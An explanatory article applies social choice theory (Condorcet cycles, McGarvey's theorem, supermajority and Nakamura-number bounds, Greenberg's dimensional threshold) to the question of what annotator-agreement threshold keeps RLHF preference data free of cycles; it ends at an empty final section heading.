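# What agreement threshold makes aggregated human feedback free of preference cycles

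## What is a preference cycle, and why does it matter for training on human feedback?

Developers train large language models on people's judgments about which of several answers to the same prompt are better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People called annotators compare answers in pairs, though some projects use another AI model in their place. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a single score, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

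When annotators disagree, their majority preferences can form a preference cycle, a chain that leads back to where it started. For example, one majority prefers response A to response B, a different majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because any score that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, which contradicts the third majority. One proposed remedy is to train only on comparisons where a large enough share of the annotators agree. Working out how large that share must be requires knowing what kind of disagreement produces a cycle and what problems a cycle causes.

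### From comparisons to scores

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out. Some projects instead ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs.

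The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y given a prompt x. To learn these numbers from choices, developers need a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = e^r(x, y) / (e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y′))

Here P is the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises to 73% if y scores 1 higher and 88% if y scores 2 higher. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the preferred response's score increases relative to the rejected one's.

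The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for one prompt changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition. The scores rank responses to the same prompt but have no common zero across prompts, which is why we look for cycles one prompt at a time.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score for everyone, so it treats disagreement as noise around a shared taste. Some disagreement surely is noise. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists cultural context, along with time pressure and ambiguity, among the influences on these judgments, and two careful people can want different things from an answer. When they do, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting one score amounts to holding a vote. Many developers vote explicitly by labeling each pair with the majority's choice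 and discarding how people split.

An agreement threshold is a stricter version of that step. The agreement share of a comparison is the fraction of annotators who prefer the more popular response, and a threshold t keeps only comparisons whose share is strictly greater than t. A threshold of 1/2 removes only exact ties. At higher thresholds, the remaining comparisons form a supermajority relation.

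### Condorcet's three annotators

The smallest cycle comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who described it in 1785. Put in terms of AI feedback, it needs three annotators and three responses to one prompt. Suppose the first annotator cares mostly about accuracy, the second about brevity and the third about warmth, and that they rank the responses like this:

| Annotator | Cares most about | Ranking |
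|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | A over B over C |
| 2 | Brevity | B over C over A |
| 3 | Warmth | C over A over B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each annotator has a consistent ranking from best to worst, but combining the three rankings produces a cycle in which two-thirds of the annotators support each preference.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 66.7% chance of being preferred corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69. A's score would therefore have to be 0.69 higher than B's, B's 0.69 higher than C's, and C's 0.69 higher than A's. These gaps would sum to 2.08, but the score gaps around any cycle must sum to zero. The model fits best by giving A, B and C equal scores, so it predicts a 50% chance for each pair even though two-thirds of the annotators agree.

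Adding annotators would not remove the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the example for a whole population, with a third holding each ranking. A thousand annotators drawn from that population would produce shares close to two-thirds on every link, so a bigger sample only makes the cycle more certain. Using a threshold to filter out careless labels would not remove the cycle either, because Condorcet's annotators produce it without any. A 60% threshold keeps all three links, since each has two-thirds agreement.

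Two-thirds is also the highest level of support that all three preferences in a three-way cycle can reach when every annotator has a consistent ranking. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, note that a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. Average support across the three is therefore at most two-thirds, and the weakest cannot exceed that average.

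### Any pattern of majorities can occur

Even when every annotator is consistent, majority preferences can form any pattern, not just the cycle in Condorcet's example. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any pattern of majority preferences over a finite number of alternatives, there is a group of people with strict and consistent individual rankings whose majority votes produce it.

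The proof builds the pattern one pair at a time, using two annotators for each pair. For a pair in which the pattern has x over y, the first annotator ranks x first, y second, and all the other responses below them in some order. The second ranks the other responses first, in the reverse of that order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, but they disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Covering every pair of m responses this way takes m(m − 1) annotators.

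Later work reduced the number of annotators needed. Shelah, in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, credits Paul Erdős and Leo Moser with a construction that needs only on the order of m/log m. Exact results exist for panels of the size that annotation projects can afford. Three people can produce every possible pattern on up to seven responses, and five can do so on up to twelve, as Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) found by computer search in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*. Using a small panel therefore doesn't rule out cycles. But these results only establish which patterns are possible, and three real annotators may still rarely produce some of them.

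McGarvey's construction gives some reason to think a threshold could help, because each of its majorities is only two votes ahead. With five responses and twenty annotators, every majority has 11 of 20 votes, or 55%, so a 60% threshold would discard them all. Kalai's *Social Indeterminacy* (2004) extended the theorem from simple majority to a wide class of voting rules, but only ones under which one side of every pair must win. That excludes supermajority rules, which can leave a pair undecided. A higher threshold might therefore rule out some of the preference patterns that McGarvey showed are possible under simple majority.

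### Transitive, acyclic, undominated

Someone who wants pooled preferences to be "consistent" might mean any of three things, and after filtering they come apart.

The most demanding condition is transitivity, which requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Acyclicity is weaker. Blair (1987), in *Acyclicity*, defines it as the absence of any chain of strict preferences, of any length, that returns to its starting point. An even weaker condition is that there is an undominated response, meaning one that no other response beats at the given threshold. A transitive relation is always acyclic, and an acyclic relation on a finite set always has an undominated response, but neither converse holds.

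Filtering comparisons by agreement easily breaks transitivity. For example, five of ten annotators might rank the responses A, B, C; two might rank them C, A, B; and the other three might rank them B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A, respectively. Seven of the ten then prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer A to C. A 65% threshold keeps the first two comparisons and drops the third, so the remaining set is not transitive. It is still acyclic, and a reward model can score A above B and B above C without contradicting either comparison. A developer who insisted on transitivity would reject a usable set of comparisons.

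Requiring only that some response be undominated is too weak a condition. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The fourth is preferred to each of the others, by 53%, 52% and 51% of the population. Among the other three, 51% prefer the first to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. The fourth response is therefore a clear winner, but the other three form a cycle. Developers could ignore the cycle if they only wanted the single best response. But a reward model also has to rank the other three, because the language model will often produce a response that isn't the best, and training then has to push it in some direction.

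Transitivity and acyclicity are equivalent for bare majorities without ties, so people often treat them as the same. When every pair has a winner, a relation with no cycles is transitive, and checking for cycles of length three is enough to rule out all cycles. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan point out that this shortcut fails when some pairs are undecided. For example, a threshold might keep A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but leave A versus C and B versus D undecided. These preferences form a cycle of length four but contain none of length three, so checking only for cycles of length three would miss it.

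### Why a score needs acyclicity

Acyclicity is the property that matters for a reward model because the responses can be ranked from best to worst in agreement with every surviving comparison exactly when those comparisons contain no cycles.

If a set of responses is acyclic, we can score them in a way that agrees with every surviving comparison. We start from any response and keep moving to one that beats it. We can never return to an earlier response, since that would be a cycle, and there are only finitely many responses, so we eventually reach one that nothing beats. We give it the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the process with the remaining responses, assigning a lower score each time. Each response is scored only after all those that beat it, so they all have higher scores.

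If the preferences contain a cycle, this procedure goes around it forever, and no other procedure would work either, because each member of the cycle loses to another. No score r can represent the cycle, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself.

The score ranks some pairs that the data leave unranked. In the ten-annotator example, it places A above C although the threshold removed that comparison, and when no chain of comparisons connects two responses, the score can place either one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a version of the result that allows for unranked pairs. In this version, A counts as preferred to B only when A's score exceeds B's by more than some positive margin, which can differ from pair to pair. A dropped comparison is then a pair whose scores differ by no more than its margin.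 On a finite set, scores and margins that reproduce the preferences exist if and only if the preferences are acyclic.

Liu and colleagues brought this line of thought to language models. They call a reward model faithful to a population in a deliberately weak sense: whenever more than half of the people prefer y to y′, the score of y must be higher. The score need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula or get any of the percentages right. Their theorem is that such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Because the requirement is so weak, the negative half is strong. When there is a cycle, no cleverer choice of formula or larger network will rescue a single score. (They also prove that a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows, if annotators draw their rankings at random from certain distributions.)

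Their analysis assumes that every individual ranks all the responses strictly, with no ties or cycles, and that no pair of responses splits the population exactly in half. Only the no-ties assumption appears in the statement of the theorem. The list-making argument above depends on neither assumption, because it takes the surviving comparisons as given, however they were produced. So the result holds for any threshold, not just a bare majority. A score that agrees with every surviving comparison exists exactly when those comparisons contain no cycle.

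Liu and colleagues treat "acyclic" and "transitive" as equivalent and reduce the search for cycles to a search for triangles. Both steps require every pair to have a winner. An odd number of annotators guarantees this at t = 1/2, but an even number does not. For example, MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has four annotations per comparison, which can split two against two. The assumption that each annotator has a strict ranking matters when determining which thresholds exclude cycles. If annotators could each prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they might support a cycle unanimously, and no threshold would remove it.

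The theorem guarantees only that a suitable score exists. Bradley–Terry training on the full split of votes might not find it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, with unlimited data this training ranks responses by their average support against the other candidates, and that order can differ from the majorities' order even when there is no cycle. Training on a single label for each surviving pair avoids this problem if the labels are acyclic and the scores can take any value, because the loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero, and does so only when the scores are in the right order.

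### Two responses per prompt cannot show a cycle

A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with an annotated comparison for every link. Much preference data does not meet this condition. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the input to reward modeling as a collection of prompts, each with two candidate responses and a label. A dataset in this format cannot contain a cycle, so the absence of cycles is not evidence that the annotators' preferences are free of them. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, hence six possible pairs, and rates each response on four aspects such as honesty and helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used it to construct artificial cycles by choosing three responses and comparing each pair on a different aspect. These cycles show only that the format has room for real ones.

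Preference cycles can still be a problem when a dataset has only two responses per prompt. During training, the reward model has to score many new responses to a single prompt, and the population may well have cyclic preferences among them that no recorded comparison reveals. The model also applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the construction of a large preference dataset, locates cycles in clusters of inconsistent labels "over similar prompts and responses". The labels on three nearly identical prompts with one pair each could therefore form a cycle, and a filter that checks each prompt separately would miss it.

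## How high must the threshold be if nothing is known about the annotators?

With m responses to a prompt, a threshold of (m − 1)/m rules out every preference cycle, whatever the annotators prefer. The threshold is two-thirds for three responses, 75% for four and 80% for five. This guarantee requires that each annotator's own preferences contain no cycle and that the same annotators judge every pair, so that all the agreement shares have the same denominator. The annotators can otherwise split into any number of opposed groups, and they need not resemble any wider population.

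### Every cycle has a weak link

The two-thirds limit on three-way cycles extends to longer ones. Suppose the annotators' preferences form a cycle through k responses: y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, and so on until y_k over y₁. An annotator who agreed with all k links would have to prefer y₁ to itself, so a consistent annotator supports at most k − 1 of them. Write s₁, …, s_k for the shares of annotators who support each link. Adding up over the whole panel gives

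s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k ≤ k − 1

The average share is therefore at most (k − 1)/k, and the weakest link's share cannot exceed the average. A cycle passes through at most m responses, so k ≤ m and (k − 1)/k ≤ (m − 1)/m. The weakest link's share is then at most (m − 1)/m. A filter that keeps only links with shares above that threshold drops this link, which breaks the cycle.

The inequality still holds if an annotator is indifferent between two responses or unable to compare them, as long as that annotator stays in the denominator and counts for neither side. It also holds for weighted shares, so developers can give trusted annotators more weight.

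### Why a lower threshold can fail

Suppose four annotators rank four responses, and their rankings are rotations of one another: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. In the cycle A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A, each annotator disagrees with only one link, the one that puts their last choice over their first. Every link therefore has three votes out of four, and any threshold below 75% keeps the whole cycle. No three of the responses form a cycle, because A against C and B against D both split two to two.

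For any m, the same construction uses m rotated rankings and gives every link in the cycle a share of exactly (m − 1)/m. Condorcet's example is the case m = 3.

When the threshold for m options is exactly (m − 1)/m, it matters whether a comparison must exceed that share or only reach it. Condorcet's three annotators give each link in the cycle exactly two-thirds support. A filter that requires more than two-thirds drops all three comparisons, while one that requires at least two-thirds keeps the cycle. A filter set to 0.66 also keeps it, since 2/3 is slightly larger. In a big panel, the two rules differ by a single vote. For four options and 100 voters, *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020) puts the requirement at 76 votes. Seventy-five is not enough, because four groups of 25 with rotated rankings would give each link exactly that many. The two rules are equivalent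 when m does not divide the number of annotators, since no share can then equal (m − 1)/m.

### Small panels soon need unanimity

Annotators come in whole numbers, so for a panel of h annotators the bound becomes a number of votes:

q = ⌊(m − 1)h/m⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. Put another way, a comparison survives only if fewer than h/m annotators fail to support it.

| Responses (m) | Threshold | Votes needed, 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators | 20 annotators |
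|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | all 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 75% | all 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 80% | all 3 | all 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 7 | 85.7% | all 3 | all 5 | 9 | 18 |
| 9 | 88.9% | all 3 | all 5 | 9 | 18 |

The rule requires unanimity when there are at least as many responses as annotators. For example, a panel of three must be unanimous when there are three or more responses, and a panel of five when there are five or more.

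Because votes are whole numbers, the same vote threshold can work for different numbers of responses. With five annotators, the majority share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so four votes rule out cycles among either three or four responses. With ten annotators, nine votes are enough for five to nine responses. With four annotators, the smallest majority is three votes, or 75%, so majority cycles among three responses are impossible.

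Unanimity gives every annotator a veto over every comparison. A different rule might give annotators fewer vetoes, but *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that there is a limit. It considers rules that accept any set of individual preferences, decide each pair only from the votes on that pair, and follow the voters when they are unanimous. If such a rule never produces a cycle and there are more alternatives than voters, at least one voter can veto some critical number of the pairwise decisions.

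### The same number under different assumptions

Social choice theorists arrived at this bound several times. In *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, Usiskin (1964) found that the weakest link of a cycle among n candidates has a maximum strength of (n − 1)/n, and described this as "very easy to show". Craven derived the corresponding voting rule in 1971 for people with strict rankings. Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, covered people whose preferences need only be acyclic, and Greenberg's 1979 result for a finite set of options allowed ties. In Pongou and Tondji's comparison, all three rules require the same number of votes. This is because the counting argument assumes only that no individual can support every link of a cycle, which all three assumptions about preferences guarantee.

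Pongou and Tondji describe these results as conditions for a stable option, meaning an undominated one. This is a weaker requirement than acyclicity, but Bubboloni and Gori (2018) explain in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* that guaranteeing either one for every possible set of rankings takes the same number of votes. Above the bound there are no cycles, so some response must be undominated. Below it, rotated rankings can produce a cycle through all m responses, so every response loses to another.

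Guaranteeing transitivity would require a much higher threshold. Only unanimity is enough, even with three responses and a thousand annotators. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses BCA, another ranks them CAB, and everyone else ranks them ABC. All but one prefer A to B, and all but one prefer B to C, but two prefer C to A. A threshold that allows one dissenter therefore accepts A over B and B over C but not A over C. If the threshold allows more dissenters, the same failure occurs when that many annotators hold each minority ranking.

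### The Nakamura number

In 1979, Kenjiro Nakamura generalized the bound to rules that depend on more than the number of people who agree. A winning coalition is a group of people whose agreement is enough to settle a comparison. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) defines the Nakamura number as the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. Nakamura proved that a rule never produces a cycle from acyclic individual preferences exactly when there are fewer alternatives than this number.

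This is the counting argument in another form. Each link of a cycle needs the support of a winning coalition. If there are fewer links than the Nakamura number, the coalitions share at least one member, who would have to support every link, and no consistent annotator does that. If there are enough responses to use winning coalitions with no common member, we can assign one coalition to each link. Every annotator is then missing from at least one coalition, so each can hold a consistent ranking that supports all the links they were assigned, and together these rankings make a cycle.

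For a rule that requires q votes out of h, each winning coalition leaves out at most h − q people. The coalitions have no common member only if the people they leave out add up to the whole panel, which takes at least h/(h − q) coalitions. Rounding up gives the Nakamura number:

ν = ⌈h/(h − q)⌉

With ten annotators, a six-vote rule has a Nakamura number of 3 and is safe for at most two responses. Requiring seven votes raises the number to 4 and is safe for up to three responses, eight votes raise it to 5 and are safe for up to four, and nine raise it to 10 and are safe for up to nine. If all ten must agree, the only winning coalition is the whole panel, so winning coalitions always share members and the rule is safe for any number of responses.

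*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) extends the calculation to other classes of rules, including ones that give some votes more weight. Developers could use the number to check a filter that has no single threshold. For example, they might keep a comparison only if four of five staff reviewers and seven of ten contractors agree on it. The staff rule has a Nakamura number of 5 and the contractor rule has 4. Coalitions under the combined rule have no common member only if they share no staff reviewer and no contractor, so the combined rule takes the larger number, 5, and is safe for four responses. Giving one reviewer a veto over every comparison would make any rule safe, but the filter would then never keep a comparison that this reviewer rejects.

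### No threshold short of unanimity works for every m

A threshold t prevents cycles on prompts with up to 1/(1 − t) responses, which follows from solving t = (m − 1)/m for m. A 60% threshold guarantees this only for two responses, which can't form a cycle anyway. A 70% threshold prevents cycles among up to three responses, 80% among five, 90% among ten and 95% among twenty. For any threshold below 100%, a large enough set of responses and annotators can produce a cycle in which every preference passes the threshold. In *Respecting Linear Orders for Supermajority Rules*, Okumura (2023) also defines the rule as "more than" a given share, and uses Greenberg's theorem to reach the same conclusion, that cycles remain possible unless the required share is almost 1.

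For preference data, m is the number of responses to one prompt, because annotators compare responses only within a prompt and no cycle can run from one prompt to another. A dataset with 100,000 prompts and four responses to each therefore has m = 4, not 400,000, and needs a threshold of 75%. The threshold can be lower still if annotators compare only some of the pairs, because it depends on the longest cycle that the compared pairs could form. If they compare every new response only with one fixed reference answer, no cycle can form.

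The value of m can also be larger than it looks. If a developer treats near-identical prompts as one, the responses to all of them count toward m. And the guarantee covers only the responses that people compared, not the new ones that a reward model has to score during training.

The threshold needed to rule out a cycle also depends on the cycle's length. Bubboloni and Gori show that, among h annotators, a cycle of length k is possible exactly when the number of votes required is at most (k − 1)h/k. A threshold of 70% therefore eliminates all three-way cycles, but with nine responses it can leave cycles of length four to nine. Checking every triple after filtering at 70% will find no cycles, even if longer ones remain.

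Knowing something about the annotators can limit how high the threshold must be. Usiskin also solved the case where people's scores for different responses are statistically independent, meaning that how much someone likes one response doesn't help predict how much they like another. In a three-way cycle, the preference with the least support can then have at most 61.8%. For instance, everyone might give response A two points, while 61.8% give B three points and the rest give it none, and 61.8% give C one point and the rest give it four. If the scores for B and C are independent, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with 61.8% support. The maximum rises to two-thirds for four responses and 73.2% for ten, but it never exceeds 75%, so a 75% threshold would be enough for a large population and any number of responses.

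I would not assume that an annotator's judgments of answers to the same prompt are independent, though. Someone who dislikes long answers will mark down all the long ones, and the rotated rankings depend on this kind of connection between judgments.

### Some sets of rankings are safe at a lower threshold

The worst case arises only when annotators split almost equally among rotated rankings. Okumura's five-option example shows how far actual votes can be from that split. Everyone prefers a to e, an inferior copy of a. Seventy percent prefer both a and e to b, 66% prefer b to c, and 64% prefer c to both a and e. Option d loses to each of the others by 60% to 40%.

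The bound for five options is 80%, and only one of the ten comparisons, the unanimous one, passes that threshold. A threshold of 64% keeps four comparisons and still removes every cycle, because each cycle includes a comparison with exactly 64% support. Neither threshold keeps any comparison involving d, so a scoring that agrees with all the remaining comparisons could still put d first.

Xefteris (2011), in *Consistency in (Super-)Majority Decision*, looked for a condition that determines whether one particular set of rankings is safe under a given rule. The method takes three responses at a time and assumes an odd number of annotators with strict rankings. It begins by removing pairs of annotators with exactly opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, since their votes cancel on every comparison. At most three different rankings remain. Here is how it works for a panel of eleven:

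| Ranking | Annotators | Left after canceling |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 3 |
| BCA | 3 | 2 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 |

Canceling removes two pairs and leaves r = 7 people. Each pair contributed one vote to each side, so a rule that required q votes out of eleven now requires s = q − 2 out of seven. Xefteris proved that the result is transitive in just two situations: either some response comes first or last for at least s of the remaining people, or every response comes first for more than r − s of them and last for more than r − s of them. In the second situation, more than r − s people oppose each possible preference between two responses, so none gets the required s votes.

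In the full panel, seven of the eleven annotators prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. A simple majority rule keeps all three comparisons, which form a cycle. Requiring seven votes removes C over A and breaks the cycle. The worst-case bound would require eight votes, which would remove all three comparisons.

In this example, the seven-vote rule fails Xefteris's condition because A beats B and B beats C while A and C remain undecided. The eight-vote rule satisfies it, although all three responses are then tied. This is the opposite of what we need. The condition requires transitivity even for undecided pairs, which is far more than a score needs.

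Canceling still helps find three-way cycles. A cycle exists exactly when the rankings left after canceling are three rotations of one another and at most r − s people hold each one. With seven votes required, r − s is 2, but three people hold ABC, so there is no cycle.

With four or more responses, it is simpler to test the kept comparisons directly with the scoring procedure from the previous section. The procedure fails only if the comparisons contain a cycle. Raising the threshold until the test succeeds gives the lowest safe value for that prompt, such as 64% in Okumura's example. That value depends on the votes already collected, so it may not be safe for the next prompt.

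## Is a lower threshold enough if preferences vary along few dimensions?

If annotators' preferences vary along only d dimensions, a threshold of d/(d + 1) rules out every cycle, however many responses they compare. The threshold is 66.7% for two dimensions, 75% for three and 85.7% for six. The counting bound, (m − 1)/m, instead rises toward unanimity as the number of responses, m, grows. But using the dimension-based threshold requires a reliable estimate of d, which is much harder to get than a count of responses.

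### Ideal points and feature weights

Political scientists usually describe such preferences with the spatial model, which Miller (2014) traces to the economist Duncan Black in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. Each option is a point in a space whose axes are the issues. Each voter has an ideal point in the same space and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever option is closer to it. For AI responses, the axes might be length and formality. Someone whose ideal is a formal answer of 200 words would prefer a formal answer of 250 words to one of 500.

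Reward models more often assume linear preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) writes the reward that person h gives to response y as

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y)

The features φ₁ to φ_d are the same for everyone, but each person h has their own weights w_h. A weight can be negative, so one annotator can reward jokes that another penalizes. "Linear" restricts only how people combine the features, which can be complicated functions of the text. Halpern and colleagues describe one common choice, which is to use the inputs to the final layer of a pretrained language model as the features. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses such features too, and treats a person's preference as a direction in the space they span.

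In both models, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates annotators who prefer A to B from those who prefer B to A, with a half-space on each side. With linear preferences, an annotator with weights w prefers A to B when w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0, so the hyperplane passes through the origin. With ideal points, the hyperplane lies halfway between A and B, at right angles to the line joining them.

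Ideal-point preferences are a special case of linear preferences with one more feature. The squared distance from an ideal point z to a response a is ‖z‖² − 2z · a + ‖a‖². The first term is the same for every response, so only the other two affect the ranking. An annotator with an ideal point in d dimensions therefore ranks responses as a linear score on d ordinary features plus ‖a‖² would, and every annotator gives ‖a‖² the same weight.

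### One dimension is safe and two are not

Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on a line, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option by simple majority. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of their ideal point. Miller proves that under any majority or supermajority rule on a line, if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z. A threshold of 1/2 is therefore enough to make the surviving comparisons transitive, and so free of cycles.

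Condorcet's cycle cannot occur here because it requires each of the three responses to be somebody's last choice, and the middle of three points on a line is never anyone's last choice. If preferences are linear in a single feature, everyone ranks the responses in one order or its exact reverse, so the larger group wins every comparison.

Adding a second dimension removes this guarantee. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a point is undominated under simple majority only if voters on one side of it are offset by voters directly opposite, a balance that is easily upset. Crès and Ünver (2005) write in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* that such a point typically does not exist. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, without one, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from any option to any other. Miller thinks the usual word for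 this, "chaotic", may be an exaggeration, but a reward model cannot represent even one small cycle.

Three annotators in a plane can produce Condorcet's cycle. Suppose they sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and each side has one response a third of the way along it, measured in the same direction around the triangle. Each annotator is 0.33 from one response, 0.67 from another and 0.88 from the third. If annotators prefer nearer responses, their rankings are rotations of one another.

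### Greenberg's theorem

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found that an undominated point exists for every possible group of voters if and only if the threshold is at least d/(d + 1), where d is the dimension of the set of options. The result assumes that this set is convex (any point between two options is also an option) and compact (closed and bounded). It also assumes that preferences are continuous and convex, so someone who likes two options at least as much as a third also likes everything between those two at least as much as the third.

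The "only if" half comes from a worst case that Crès and Ünver describe, in which d + 1 annotators are at the corners of a d-dimensional simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). For any response outside the simplex, the nearest point of the simplex is closer to every annotator, so they unanimously prefer it.

A response inside the simplex does slightly better. At least one face does not contain it, and d of the annotators are at that face's corners. The nearest point on that face is closer to all d of them, so they prefer it. In the triangle, for example, the center is 0.58 from each corner, but the midpoint of a side is 0.50 from the two annotators at its ends. For every point, therefore, at least d of the d + 1 annotators prefer some other point, and any threshold below d/(d + 1) leaves every point dominated.

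For d = 1 the formula gives 50%, which matches Black's result. For d = 3 it already gives 75%, and Crès and Ünver remark that real constitutions and corporate charters very rarely require more than about 70%.

### From an undominated point to no cycles

Greenberg's theorem does not rule out cycles. Suppose four responses A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a square, in that order, and four annotators hold the rotated rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. These rankings are compatible with convex preferences. For the first annotator, the points at least as good as A could be just that corner, those at least as good as B could be the side AB, those at least as good as C the triangle ABC, and those at least as good as D the whole square. (Thickening these regions slightly makes the preferences continuous as well.)

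The square is two-dimensional, so a 70% threshold guarantees an undominated point somewhere in it. But the cycle that these rankings produce has 75% support on every link, so a 70% threshold does not remove it. Greenberg's guarantee applies to the whole square, and a finite list of responses is not a convex set. The undominated point may therefore be a response that no model wrote.

Cycles disappear at a threshold of d/(d + 1) if a hyperplane splits the annotators in every comparison, as it does with linear preferences or ideal points. The proof uses Helly's theorem that if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common.

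A cycle ranks y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, and so on back to y₁. The annotators who support each link occupy a half-space, which is convex. No point can lie in all of these half-spaces, because an annotator there would prefer y₁ to itself. By Helly's theorem, some group of at most d + 1 of these half-spaces also has no point in common, so every annotator fails to support at least one of the corresponding links. The earlier counting argument applies to these links, so the least-supported one has the support of at most d/(d + 1) of annotators, and a filter at that threshold drops it.

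For linear preferences, we can prove the crucial step without Helly's theorem:

1. For each link of the cycle, let v_i be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. Going around the cycle returns to the starting response, so the v_i add up to zero. Give each link a coefficient c_i = 1, so that the sum of the c_i v_i is zero.
2. If there are more than d + 1 links, look for numbers a_i, not all zero, such that the a_i v_i add up to zero and the a_i themselves add up to zero. These conditions amount to d + 1 equations with more than d + 1 unknowns, so a solution exists, and some of the a_i must be positive.
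3. Subtract a growing multiple of each a_i from c_i until the first coefficient reaches zero, and drop that link. The remaining c_i v_i still add up to zero. The coefficients keep the same positive total, so they cannot all have vanished.
4. Repeat until at most d + 1 links remain. An annotator who supported all of them would have w · v_i > 0 for each one, so the sum of the c_i (w · v_i) would be positive. But that sum is w · 0, which is zero.

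No lower threshold works for every population with linear preferences. With d features, annotators can hold any ranking of d + 1 responses whose features are in general position. So if annotators split evenly among the d + 1 rotations of one ranking, exactly d/(d + 1) of them agree with each pairwise preference in the resulting cycle.

The threshold is lower if every annotator gives the same feature a positive weight, for instance because nobody prefers the less accurate of two otherwise equal answers. Multiplying all of one person's weights by the same positive number does not change that person's ranking, so we can rescale everyone's weights so that accuracy has weight 1. Only d − 1 weights then vary, and the threshold falls to (d − 1)/d. If there are two features and everyone wants more of the first, a simple majority is enough. This also explains why the threshold for ideal points in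 d dimensions is only d/(d + 1), even though they amount to linear preferences over d + 1 features.

### Which bound is lower?

Since both bounds hold, developers can use the smaller of (m − 1)/m and d/(d + 1). The differences between m responses span at most m − 1 dimensions. If preferences vary along all of them, d = m − 1 and the two bounds are equal. Knowing d therefore lowers the threshold only when there are at least d + 2 responses.

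| Dimensions (d) | Threshold d/(d + 1) | Responses needed before it beats (m − 1)/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 4 |
| 3 | 75% | 5 |
| 6 | 85.7% | 8 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 12 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 34 |
| 4,096 | 99.98% | 4,098 |

Suppose annotators compare nine responses to a prompt and their preferences vary along two dimensions. The counting bound is 88.9% and the dimension bound is 66.7%. Using the dimension bound lowers the votes needed from nine to seven on a panel of ten, and from eighteen to fourteen on a panel of twenty. On a panel of three, both bounds require unanimity.

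In the opposite case, annotators compare four responses and the developer takes d to be the width of the reward model's embedding. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Setting d = 4,096 gives a threshold of 99.98%, which requires unanimity on any panel of up to 4,097 people. The counting bound is already 75%, so the dimension bound doesn't lower the threshold.

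Another advantage of the dimension bound is that it covers the new answers a reward model has to score. If a population's preferences really had six dimensions, no set of responses, including ones nobody has compared, could form a cycle in which every link has more than 85.7% support.

### How many dimensions do human preferences have?

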